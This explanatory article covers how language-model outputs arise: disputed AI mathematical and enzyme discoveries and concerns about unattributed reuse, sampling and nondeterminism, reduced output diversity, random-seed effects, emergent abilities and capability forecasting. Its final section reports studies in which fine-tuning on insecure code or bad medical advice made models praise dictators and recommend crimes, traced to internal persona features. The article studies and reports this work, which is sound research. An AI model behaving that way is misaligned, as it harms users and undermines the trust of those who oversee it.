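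This design makes it very unlikely that a model had read the mathematicians' own proofs, but somebody else could have published an equivalent result under another name without the mathematicians knowing. Experts at the company had believed the proof that was later withdrawn, so a claim of success is weak evidence until outsiders have checked the argument.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. It concerns the number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found grids that do slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. If u(n) is the largest possible number of pairs, the conjecture and its negation are

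$$u(n)\le n^{1+o(1)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad u(n)\ge n^{1+\delta}\ \text{ for infinitely many } n$$

Here o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows, and δ is a fixed positive number. A disproof therefore needs a family of arrangements whose advantage over the grid keeps growing. OpenAI said outside mathematicians had checked the proof.

Even without access to the training corpus, there is good reason to think the model did not copy its counterexample. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for 80 years, and a published counterexample would have ended that work. The model may well have taken each of its methods from existing papers, but most human mathematicians do the same.

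The case is weaker for the largest release so far. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. They include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026), OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

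A Lean proof that passes the check is very strong evidence that the formal statement is true. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. The check also doesn't show whether a proof is new, because Lean would accept one copied from a textbook. Mathematicians can't referee 722 papers in a few days, so it will take much longer to learn how many of the results are new and how many of those matter.

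These results show that systems built around language models can produce new mathematics, but not how much of that ability comes from pre-training. The systems also used reinforcement learning, search or tools, each of which can supply something that next-token prediction does not. Reinforcement learning can reward a proof for being correct, even if it resembles nothing in the training data. Search makes rare successes usable. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000, then 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one, which a proof-checking program can then identify.

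### Mossel's objection

Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that nobody can currently tell such discoveries from unattributed reuse. Whether a lemma is evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism depends on how closely it resembles anything in the training data. The developers of the major commercial models don't release their training data, so outsiders cannot check. Even with access, they might miss an earlier proof written in another language or in different terms.

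Mossel describes how this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A researcher asks a model for a proof, then asks whether the result is known. The model replies that it could not find the result by searching, and the researcher declares it new. Mossel adds that published claims usually come without the full conversation, so readers cannot tell how much the researchers contributed through their prompts. Readers also rarely learn how many attempts failed, and the developer may have updated the model by the time others try to repeat the work.

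He concludes from this that claims of machine reasoning cannot be refuted, and so do not meet Karl Popper's standard for a scientific statement. That goes too far, because anyone who finds an earlier publication of the same proof has refuted the claim that it is new, even without access to the corpus. But because the training data is closed, no one can confirm that no source exists. This matters less for a famous question, since specialists would probably have noticed a published answer, than for an obscure lemma, which could go unnoticed in an old paper for decades.

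Two of Mossel's examples also fit his argument poorly, because neither involves a language model trained on papers. AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system from 2022, found new ways to multiply matrices, and other researchers later showed that standard search methods could find some of them. GNoME proposed 2.2 million crystal structures, but chemists judged many of them to be unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. These cases give reason to doubt inflated claims of discovery, but they don't show copying. His third example is more relevant. Language models did worse on school mathematics problems when researchers changed the names or numbers, which suggests that they relied partly on problems they had seen. But that 2024 experiment tested models much weaker than the ones behind the new proofs.

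### The enzyme dispute and the evidence that would settle it

A dispute in September 2026 involved another possible route. Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen says that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times (2026) covered the group's account in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

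If the group is right that it shared the findings first, a search of the pre-training corpus might find nothing and still not settle where Claude's contribution came from. An idea can also reach a model through a conversation, later training on conversations, or a web search during the task. But two groups can find the same thing independently, so even if the Copenhagen researchers were first, that would not prove Claude's contribution came from them.

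For any claimed discovery, Mossel asks developers to publish the training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model's design and weights, and the complete record of prompts and responses. He considers the data the most important and the conversation record the easiest to provide. He names IBM's Granite models as an exception to the general secrecy, and Olmo 3 is another. For the enzyme, the useful records would be dated laboratory notes, the conversations on both sides, and a log of whether any of the group's material entered Claude's training or its context.

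A search of the training data could miss a paraphrased source, and a match would not establish that the model had used it. If the full list of the model's attempts shows many failures that gradually come closer to a proof, the model is less likely to be reciting one. However, a reinforcement-learning system might also produce such a list while working towards an answer it partly remembers.

Developers could avoid much of this investigation by having an outside body store a copy of the model's weights before anyone has solved a problem, so that the solution could not have been in the training data. The body could then run that copy without web access and record every prompt. For a laboratory science, it could register the model's prediction before the experiment. Mossel suggests an easier statistical test that compares how well a model answers questions about old results and about results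 derived after its training. If the newer questions are no harder, a large gap would suggest that the model depends on recall.

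## How random sampling varies the output, and how narrow the variety is

If a model finds a proof in one attempt out of 1,000, its attempts must differ. Most of the difference comes from sampling, which makes two long answers very unlikely to have identical wording, though their content can still be similar.

### From scores to a random choice

The temperature T is a number by which the program divides the tokens' scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. If yᵢ is the score of token i and N is the size of the vocabulary, the formula, as given in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), is

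$$p_i=\frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
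| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token and a higher one spreads it more evenly, but the tokens' ranking by probability stays the same. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

Ancestral sampling draws from the model's full distribution at temperature 1. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a limit, often 0.9. In the example at temperature 1, the first two tokens have a combined probability of 0.91, so the program discards the third and rescales the probabilities of the other two to 0.73 and 0.27.

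Over a long text, even small chances of a different token add up. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, ancestral sampling will choose it every time with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. On average, ten of the 100 tokens will be something else, and each of those becomes part of the context and changes the distributions that follow. A lower temperature makes the other tokens much less likely. If a single alternative holds the remaining 0.1 at every step, a temperature of 0.5 raises the likeliest token's probability from 0.9 to 0.988, and the chance of choosing it 100 times in a row rises to 29%.

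### Different answers at temperature 0

The draws come from a random-number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. Fixing that number makes the draws repeatable, and setting the temperature to 0 removes them. The same prompt still often gives different text, even at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats this as a separate problem with its own remedy, because the variation comes from the arithmetic.

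Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,010. A language model adds up a huge number of rounded values for every token.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the program divides up its sums, and therefore the order of addition, which can change the result. Users can't see how busy the server is, so these differences look random to them. A common explanation is instead that the processors in a graphics chip work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is mostly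 wrong for language models, because repeating exactly the same computation normally gives exactly the same result.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this setup took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

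Such changes are rare at any one token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's top choice when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%, and only where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. With a coarser number format common in deployed systems, it changed at about 1% of positions, and with a much finer one it never changed.

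At a rate of 1% per token, 63% of 100-token answers would contain at least one change if the changes were independent. In a test on school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the generated answers differed between the two batch sizes. They also found that the effect can disappear at some text lengths and return at others, so one successful repetition doesn't guarantee the next.

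### Less variety than the training text

Random sampling produces little variety when nearly all the probability is on a few continuations. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested whether models' output is less varied than the text they learned from. They took passages from the training corpora of three open models, gave each model the first few tokens of a passage (the prefix), and compared its continuations with those in the corpus.

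Their measure is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the continuation Y that remains once the prefix X is known. In its standard form, it is

$$H(Y\mid X)=-\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log P(y\mid x)$$

The exponential of this value is an effective number of continuations. If every prefix has four equally likely continuations, the effective number is 4. If one of the four has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 1.2.

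The standard formula requires many continuations of the same prefix, which a corpus rarely contains. Wu and Farnia therefore use a version that works with similarities. A separate network turns each text into a vector. For n pairs of prefix and continuation, the program fills one table, K_X, with the similarity of every two prefixes and another with the similarity of every two continuations. It multiplies the tables entry by entry to get K_XY, in which an entry is high only if both the prefixes and the continuations are alike. The measure is then

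$$H(Y\mid X)=S\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K_{XY}\right)-S\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K_X\right),\qquad S(A)=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table A. The exponential of S is 1 if all n texts are the same and n if they have nothing in common. Subtracting the second term removes the variety that comes from the prefixes themselves. The table gives the effective numbers for 20,000 pairs.

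| Source of the continuations | OLMo 1B | Pythia 1B | GPT-Neo 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Ancestral sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Nucleus sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Greedy decoding | 219 | 176 | 179 |

These numbers are not literal counts. Greedy decoding gives one continuation per prefix, so its effective number would be 1 by the standard definition. The similarity version gives 219 because it pools continuations from many related prefixes. Its values also depend on the number of pairs and on the network that produces the vectors, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. When a different network produced the vectors, the corpus still had the highest value for each model, and greedy decoding had by far the largest gap.

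Nucleus sampling and greedy decoding reduce variety because both discard possible tokens. But ancestral sampling leaves the distribution unchanged, so the gap between 339 and 297 must come from OLMo's own probabilities. This is somewhat unexpected, because the training loss heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to a token that occurs, which should discourage narrow distributions. The largest Pythia model wrote more new short runs of tokens than people did, which is compatible with this result because a text can be new to the corpus and still resemble the model's other outputs.

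The continuations in this test were only two to four tokens long, too short to show much about content. In a second test, with continuations of 16 to 64 tokens, the corpus was again more varied than the model output in every setting. For 64-token continuations of a 32-token prefix, the figures for OLMo were 585 in the corpus and 564 with ancestral sampling. With an eight-token prefix, they were 576 and 541.

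According to Wu and Farnia, the gap is smaller after long prefixes because a longer prefix leaves fewer plausible continuations. Three tokens with nothing before them are also an unusual input for a network trained on long passages, so some of the gap in the first test may come from poor predictions.

### Similar answers from different models

None of these three models had been through post-training. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covers mostly chatbots, using 100 real requests with no single right answer. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, at temperature 1 with a nucleus limit of 0.9, and measured similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models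 gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. The study compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. It found that 20–32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. Neither study collected human answers for comparison.

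Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, and 18.4% used the next most common image, a sculptor. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of images was 1.86. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

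In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared short stories by language models with stories by people. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write stories for 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers. An automatic method then picked which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story for the same prompt. In a check on 100 such comparisons, it agreed with human readers 82% of the time.

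When the reference and one of the candidates came from the same model, the method picked that candidate 80–90% of the time for most models. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, it picked the human candidate only 31% of the time. Some of this contrast is expected, because the human stories had different authors. But stories by different models were also closer to each other than to human ones. D K and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models converge on an average narrative, which resembles many individual human stories but lacks their range.

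Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid did little to vary the stories. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that prompting succeeded in varying metaphors, since replacing one image is easier than devising a different plot, and the two studies measured variety differently.

### What post-training does to variety

Post-training cannot be the only cause of narrow output, because the models that Wu and Farnia tested were less varied than their corpora even without it. Researchers disagree about whether post-training makes output narrower still. D K and Hatzel tested OLMo 3 7B after each step of its post-training. After the first step, which trains the model on example answers, the method picked the candidate from the same model 63% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the ten models. This result fits the idea that the later steps make stories more alike, but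 it comes from only one model family. It also can't be compared with the model before post-training, which could not write coherent stories.

Earlier studies also disagree about whether post-training makes wording more original. Shypula and colleagues reported that post-training increased variety in meaning. The studies probably disagree partly because they treat bad output differently. A model without post-training may look much more varied if a study counts incoherent texts than if it counts only usable ones.

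### When the choice has to come first

Temperature adds randomness separately at each token, but some texts depend on a choice made before the first word. The riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." works only if its author has the answer in mind before mentioning shoes or spies. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four toy tasks that depend on such a choice and whose outputs a program can check exactly.

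In the simplest task, the training data describe parents, each with its own children. The model has to write two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. The parent corresponds to "sneakers", because it comes last but determines the rest. In the second task, the model has to write three points in a network that are all linked to each other. In the other two, it has to write a jumbled list of links that form a circle or a line when put in order.

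The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from each other. For example, if 30 of 100 outputs are invalid, 40 are copies of training examples and 10 repeat other outputs, the score is 0.2.

Next-token training may not teach a network to choose the parent first. When the network learns to predict the parent, both children are already in its context, so it only has to learn which parent they share. It then tends to learn to predict the second child directly from the first, which takes far more data. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children, but 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

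The argument by Nagarajan and colleagues is about how much data a network needs. They do not claim that next-token training makes planning impossible. A large language model can learn to plan ahead, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it selected some of its rhymes before writing the lines that end with them.

The researchers compared next-token training with a method that also makes the network predict the whole answer at once, without seeing the answer's earlier tokens. For Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights, the second method raised the score almost fivefold on the first two tasks. Next-token training failed mostly because the model repeated training examples. In a transformer with 86 million weights, the second method helped much less or not at all. However, a diffusion model of similar size scored up to five times as high as that transformer did with next-token training.

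They also tried putting the randomness into the input, a method they call seed-conditioning. Each training example begins with a meaningless random string, and the program supplies a new one for each output. Even with greedy decoding, where the string is the only source of variation, the models produced many different valid outputs. The method did about as well as temperature sampling, and better in some settings. Without a random string, Gemma scored close to zero even with temperature sampling.

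Random strings may help because they let the network settle on a single plan at the start, whereas temperature sampling requires it to combine many possible plans into one next-token distribution. Nagarajan and colleagues call this explanation speculative and say they do not understand why strings unrelated to the examples help. For the smaller transformer, the advantage on the first two tasks depended on a common setting that limits sampling to the 50 most probable tokens.

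There is little evidence that these results hold beyond toy tasks. The researchers trained GPT-2 models to summarize news articles and compared five summaries of each article. At equal quality, the larger models trained to predict several tokens at once gave slightly more varied summaries on one of two collections of articles. The smaller models showed no gain, and on the other collection the difference was not always noticeable. Summaries are a weak test of variety, because good summaries of the same article have to resemble each other. Seed-conditioning needs special training, and Nagarajan and colleagues say it is unclear how well it would work on realistic text.

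## What the training data leaves undecided

Two models trained on the same corpus can give different answers even without random sampling, because many settings of the weights fit the corpus about equally well. Training pushes every run towards much the same probabilities for prompts that resemble plenty of text in the corpus, because predicting that text poorly raises the loss. If a prompt resembles hardly any of the corpus, the loss barely depends on what the network predicts for it, so the training seed can determine the answer.

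### Two rules that fit the same examples

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case with small transformers and artificial English. The models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" A network can do this by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. Every question in the training text fits both rules. The rules differ on "My unicorn that doesn't swim does move", which the correct rule turns into "Does my unicorn that doesn't swim move?" and the other turns into "Doesn't my unicorn that swim does move?"

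The researchers trained 80 six-layer models that differed only in their training seed, then tested them on statements that separate the two rules. Most scored 100%, which means they had learned the correct rule, but some scored 0%, which means they had learned the other one. The seed therefore determined which rule a model learned. Three-layer models scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently.

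Other sentences in the training text could make the correct rule more likely, but a few models learned the wrong one even when all of those sentences favoured the correct one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the artificial sentences were not varied enough. Real English contains questions that contradict the wrong rule, so a large model is unlikely to make this mistake. But any corpus will leave other choices open, and nobody has a list of them.

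### How far training runs agree

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how similar the predictions of such models are on ordinary text. They compared five training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, on 4,662 tokens held back from training. At each position, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions p and q of two runs:

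$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s}p(s\mid c)\,\log\frac{p(s\mid c)}{q(s\mid c)}$$

Here c is the context, and the sum runs over every possible next token s. The result is the average extra penalty for using q rather than p to predict tokens drawn from p. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose only "sat" and "slept" can come next. If p gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and q gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If q gives them 0.1 and 0.9, it is about 1.76.

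The runs did not simply become more alike as they trained.

| Training steps | Similarity between runs | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | hardly changes | give every token nearly the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | match the overall frequency of each token, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | start to use the context, each in a different way |
| 2,000 to the end | rises slowly | get better at using earlier parts of the context |

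The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs' predictions moved closer to real text while moving away from each other. This is possible because runs that share an error can each correct a different part of it. After step 2,000, larger models became similar again faster, and the smallest ones finished about as far apart as they had started.

After training, the models agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were less alike than before training, when they all gave every token nearly the same probability. Nguyen's copies of a smaller model showed a related pattern. Their stable predictions were mostly the ones that simple rules could describe. In ordinary text, the seed therefore seems to affect the subject matter more than the grammar.

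### Similar scores with different answers

Fehlauer and colleagues took their models from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, nine at each of the same five sizes. Its main finding, that pre-training is largely stable, seems to be the opposite of theirs. For a given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests improved at about the same time in nearly every run and ended at about the same level. The exceptions were two of the ten runs with 410 million weights, in which the loss suddenly jumped and accuracy dropped.

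Both findings can be true because models with equal scores can get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the runs' individual answers, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The runs had a kappa of about 0.5 for most of training. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be with four equally popular options, two runs with that kappa give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Each could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly while the two disagreed on 37 or 38 of the 100.

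High agreement is not evidence of high quality, since agreement had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models still scored poorly. The researchers suspect that the runs had the same wrong default answers at that stage.

In the two unstable runs, statistics of the weights departed from their usual course well before the scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict a run's final score from these statistics until at least step 120,000 of 143,000. One of the unstable runs is also among the five that Fehlauer and colleagues compared at that size. It is in four of the ten possible pairs, so their figures may understate how well large models normally agree.

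### Repeated runs of larger models

In recent results for models with more than a billion weights, average scores also vary little between runs, while more detailed results vary more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion weights. Their average test scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but their scores on the grammar test BLiMP varied by 1.6 points. Kim and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the average score across three seeds fell from 0.41 to 0.56 points in models with 1.34 billion weights to 0.03 to 0.09 points in models with 3.33 billion. Three runs are too few to measure a spread precisely, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

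The loss varies even less. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes models with 1.5 billion weights trained on three separate samples of text. Their losses on new text were around 3, with standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.003.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights on standard tests varied greatly across eight random seeds, even when the order of the data was the same and only the starting weights differed. A measure based on the loss on Wikipedia was fairly stable. The results described earlier were steadier, probably partly because they are averages over several tests, in which a gain on one test can cancel a loss on another.

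The seed can also matter a great deal in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, even for a larger model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a model with 35 billion weights was fine-tuned, accuracy differed more between three seeds than between any of the data sets or training methods tested. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across the same seeds, while the language and length of the model's written reasoning hardly changed.

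Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier project that trained a 7-billion-weight model ten times, but the intermediate versions are not public. Leading commercial models cost too much to train repeatedly, so outsiders can't tell how much of such a model's behaviour would change if its developer trained it again.

### A predictable average

Instead of repeating a run, developers usually train a larger model and try to forecast how good it will be. For the loss, they can do this with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to small models and then extend to a large one. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most common form:

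$$L(N,D)=e+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants estimated from the small runs. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink and the loss approaches e.

Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that particular abilities are much harder to forecast. They argue that the predictable loss still makes a large investment less risky, so companies keep building models whose abilities they cannot foresee. Besides three-digit addition, they cite the scores of DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions where guessing gives 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

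Users can also find abilities that developers did not mean to offer. The developers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic.

### Sudden jumps and how to score them

Researchers still disagree about whether sudden new abilities are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They listed 137 examples. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) responded that the sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers chose to score the models.

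A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer to a question has ten tokens, a model gets each token right with the same probability, and only a completely correct answer earns a point.

| Model | Probability of getting each token right | Average tokens right out of ten | Probability of a completely correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| smallest | 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| second | 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
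| third | 0.70 | 7 | 2.8% |
| fourth | 0.80 | 8 | 10.7% |
| fifth | 0.90 | 9 | 34.9% |
| largest | 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Each model gets about one more token right than the one before it. The last column stays close to zero for three models and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, each of the two smallest models would most likely score zero, so the test would not show the early progress.

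Schaeffer and colleagues reported this pattern in arithmetic by GPT-3 models. Improvement looked smooth when they counted how many tokens in an answer had to change to make it correct. On tests with more questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, find those curves less smooth than Schaeffer and colleagues claim. They also object to scoring arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens. If a sum is 9,724 and a model answers 2,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. A jump in completely correct answers also matters in practice, even when the progress behind it was gradual, because someone who needs the sum needs every digit. A developer could have foreseen the jump only by choosing that task in advance and measuring partial progress on it in small models.

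Some jumps also remain when the score gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues found this for three tasks that require written answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a similar result for two collections of exam questions. The probability that a model assigned to the correct option is a continuous measure, yet it began to improve only once pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level.

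### Chance differences between runs

Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the jumps are real for individual models but depend partly on luck. They trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into successes and failures, and the share of successes rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size may get a failure at one size and a success at the next, which looks like a sudden new ability.

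The two groups still appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of completely correct answers, so scoring alone cannot explain them. They found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They replaced part of the network with random values in 80 different ways, then continued training on news text mixed with 10% exam questions from MMLU. One group of models scored near zero, and the other scored at least the 25% that guessing would give. With 1.5 billion weights, all the models were in the higher group. However, the groups differed mainly in a modest skill, whether a model answered in the multiple-choice format at all.

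Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the network, using ten Pythia runs at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. In one task, the model was given a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next number. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights did, but at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

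Within a single training run, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Between the same two versions, the model developed attention patterns like those of induction heads. The researchers then ran the earlier version with the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later one, and this change alone recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the jump reflects a change in the network, although each task consisted of a single prompt and none of the models was large.

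The three explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for some of the reported jumps. Scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, some jumps remain under smoother scores, and near the size at which an ability appears, the random seed can determine whether a model has it. It is less clear how common real jumps are. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang examined two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But if different model families gain an ability at different sizes, pooling them would smooth out the jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

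### Forecasts from models that score zero

Developers may be able to forecast some abilities even when small models cannot do the task. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give small models help, for example by showing them part of a worked solution, until they score above zero. They then estimate how accuracy depends on both training and help. Without its adjustable upper and lower limits, their formula is

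$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}$$

where C is the logarithm of the computation used in training, H is the amount of help, and the β values are constants. Setting H to zero for a larger C gives a forecast for a larger model without help.

In one test, the researchers forecast a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The larger model scored 25.9%. The forecast with hints was within 3 points of that score, while the forecast without hints was off by 13 points. Across five combinations of model family and test, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

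The large models already existed, so these were not forecasts of unknown results. The largest model in the mathematics test came from a single training run, and a run with another seed might have scored differently. The method needs a known task and help from either worked solutions or a stronger model. Developers can't use it to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Narrow training with broad effects

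Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that are not apparent from the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 6,000 examples of such code are enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. This broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the effect depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

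*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rate of such responses as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers have also reproduced the effect in an open Qwen model and with other training material, such as bad medical advice.

This happens after pre-training, but it is the same kind of problem as the unicorn questions. The fine-tuning examples fit both a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves normally and a model that is malicious in general. Pre-training determines what the network already contains when fine-tuning starts, and so which of these changes is easier to make.

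There is good evidence for this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning. They found several features that represent kinds of character, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The effect also occurred in models without safety training, so the loss of that training cannot fully explain it.

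*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* finds a similar group of directions in a model before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the network's activity during fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model's activity produced misbehaviour at rates of up to 45.4%.

According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Soligo and colleagues showed that a general change of character is an easier solution for the network than a narrow one, which helps explain why the change is so broad. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models also give less stable answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so they have not simply adopted one coherent malicious character.

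It is uncertain how often this would happen in normal development. Minder and colleagues argue that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and recommend mixing in ordinary examples. The breadth of the effect also depends on the fine-tuning method, and Wang and colleagues reversed the effect with a few hundred harmless examples. But a developer has to notice the problem first, and inspecting the training examples may not reveal it. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, training a model on outdated bird names, which are harmless in themselves, unexpectedly changed its apparent identity.
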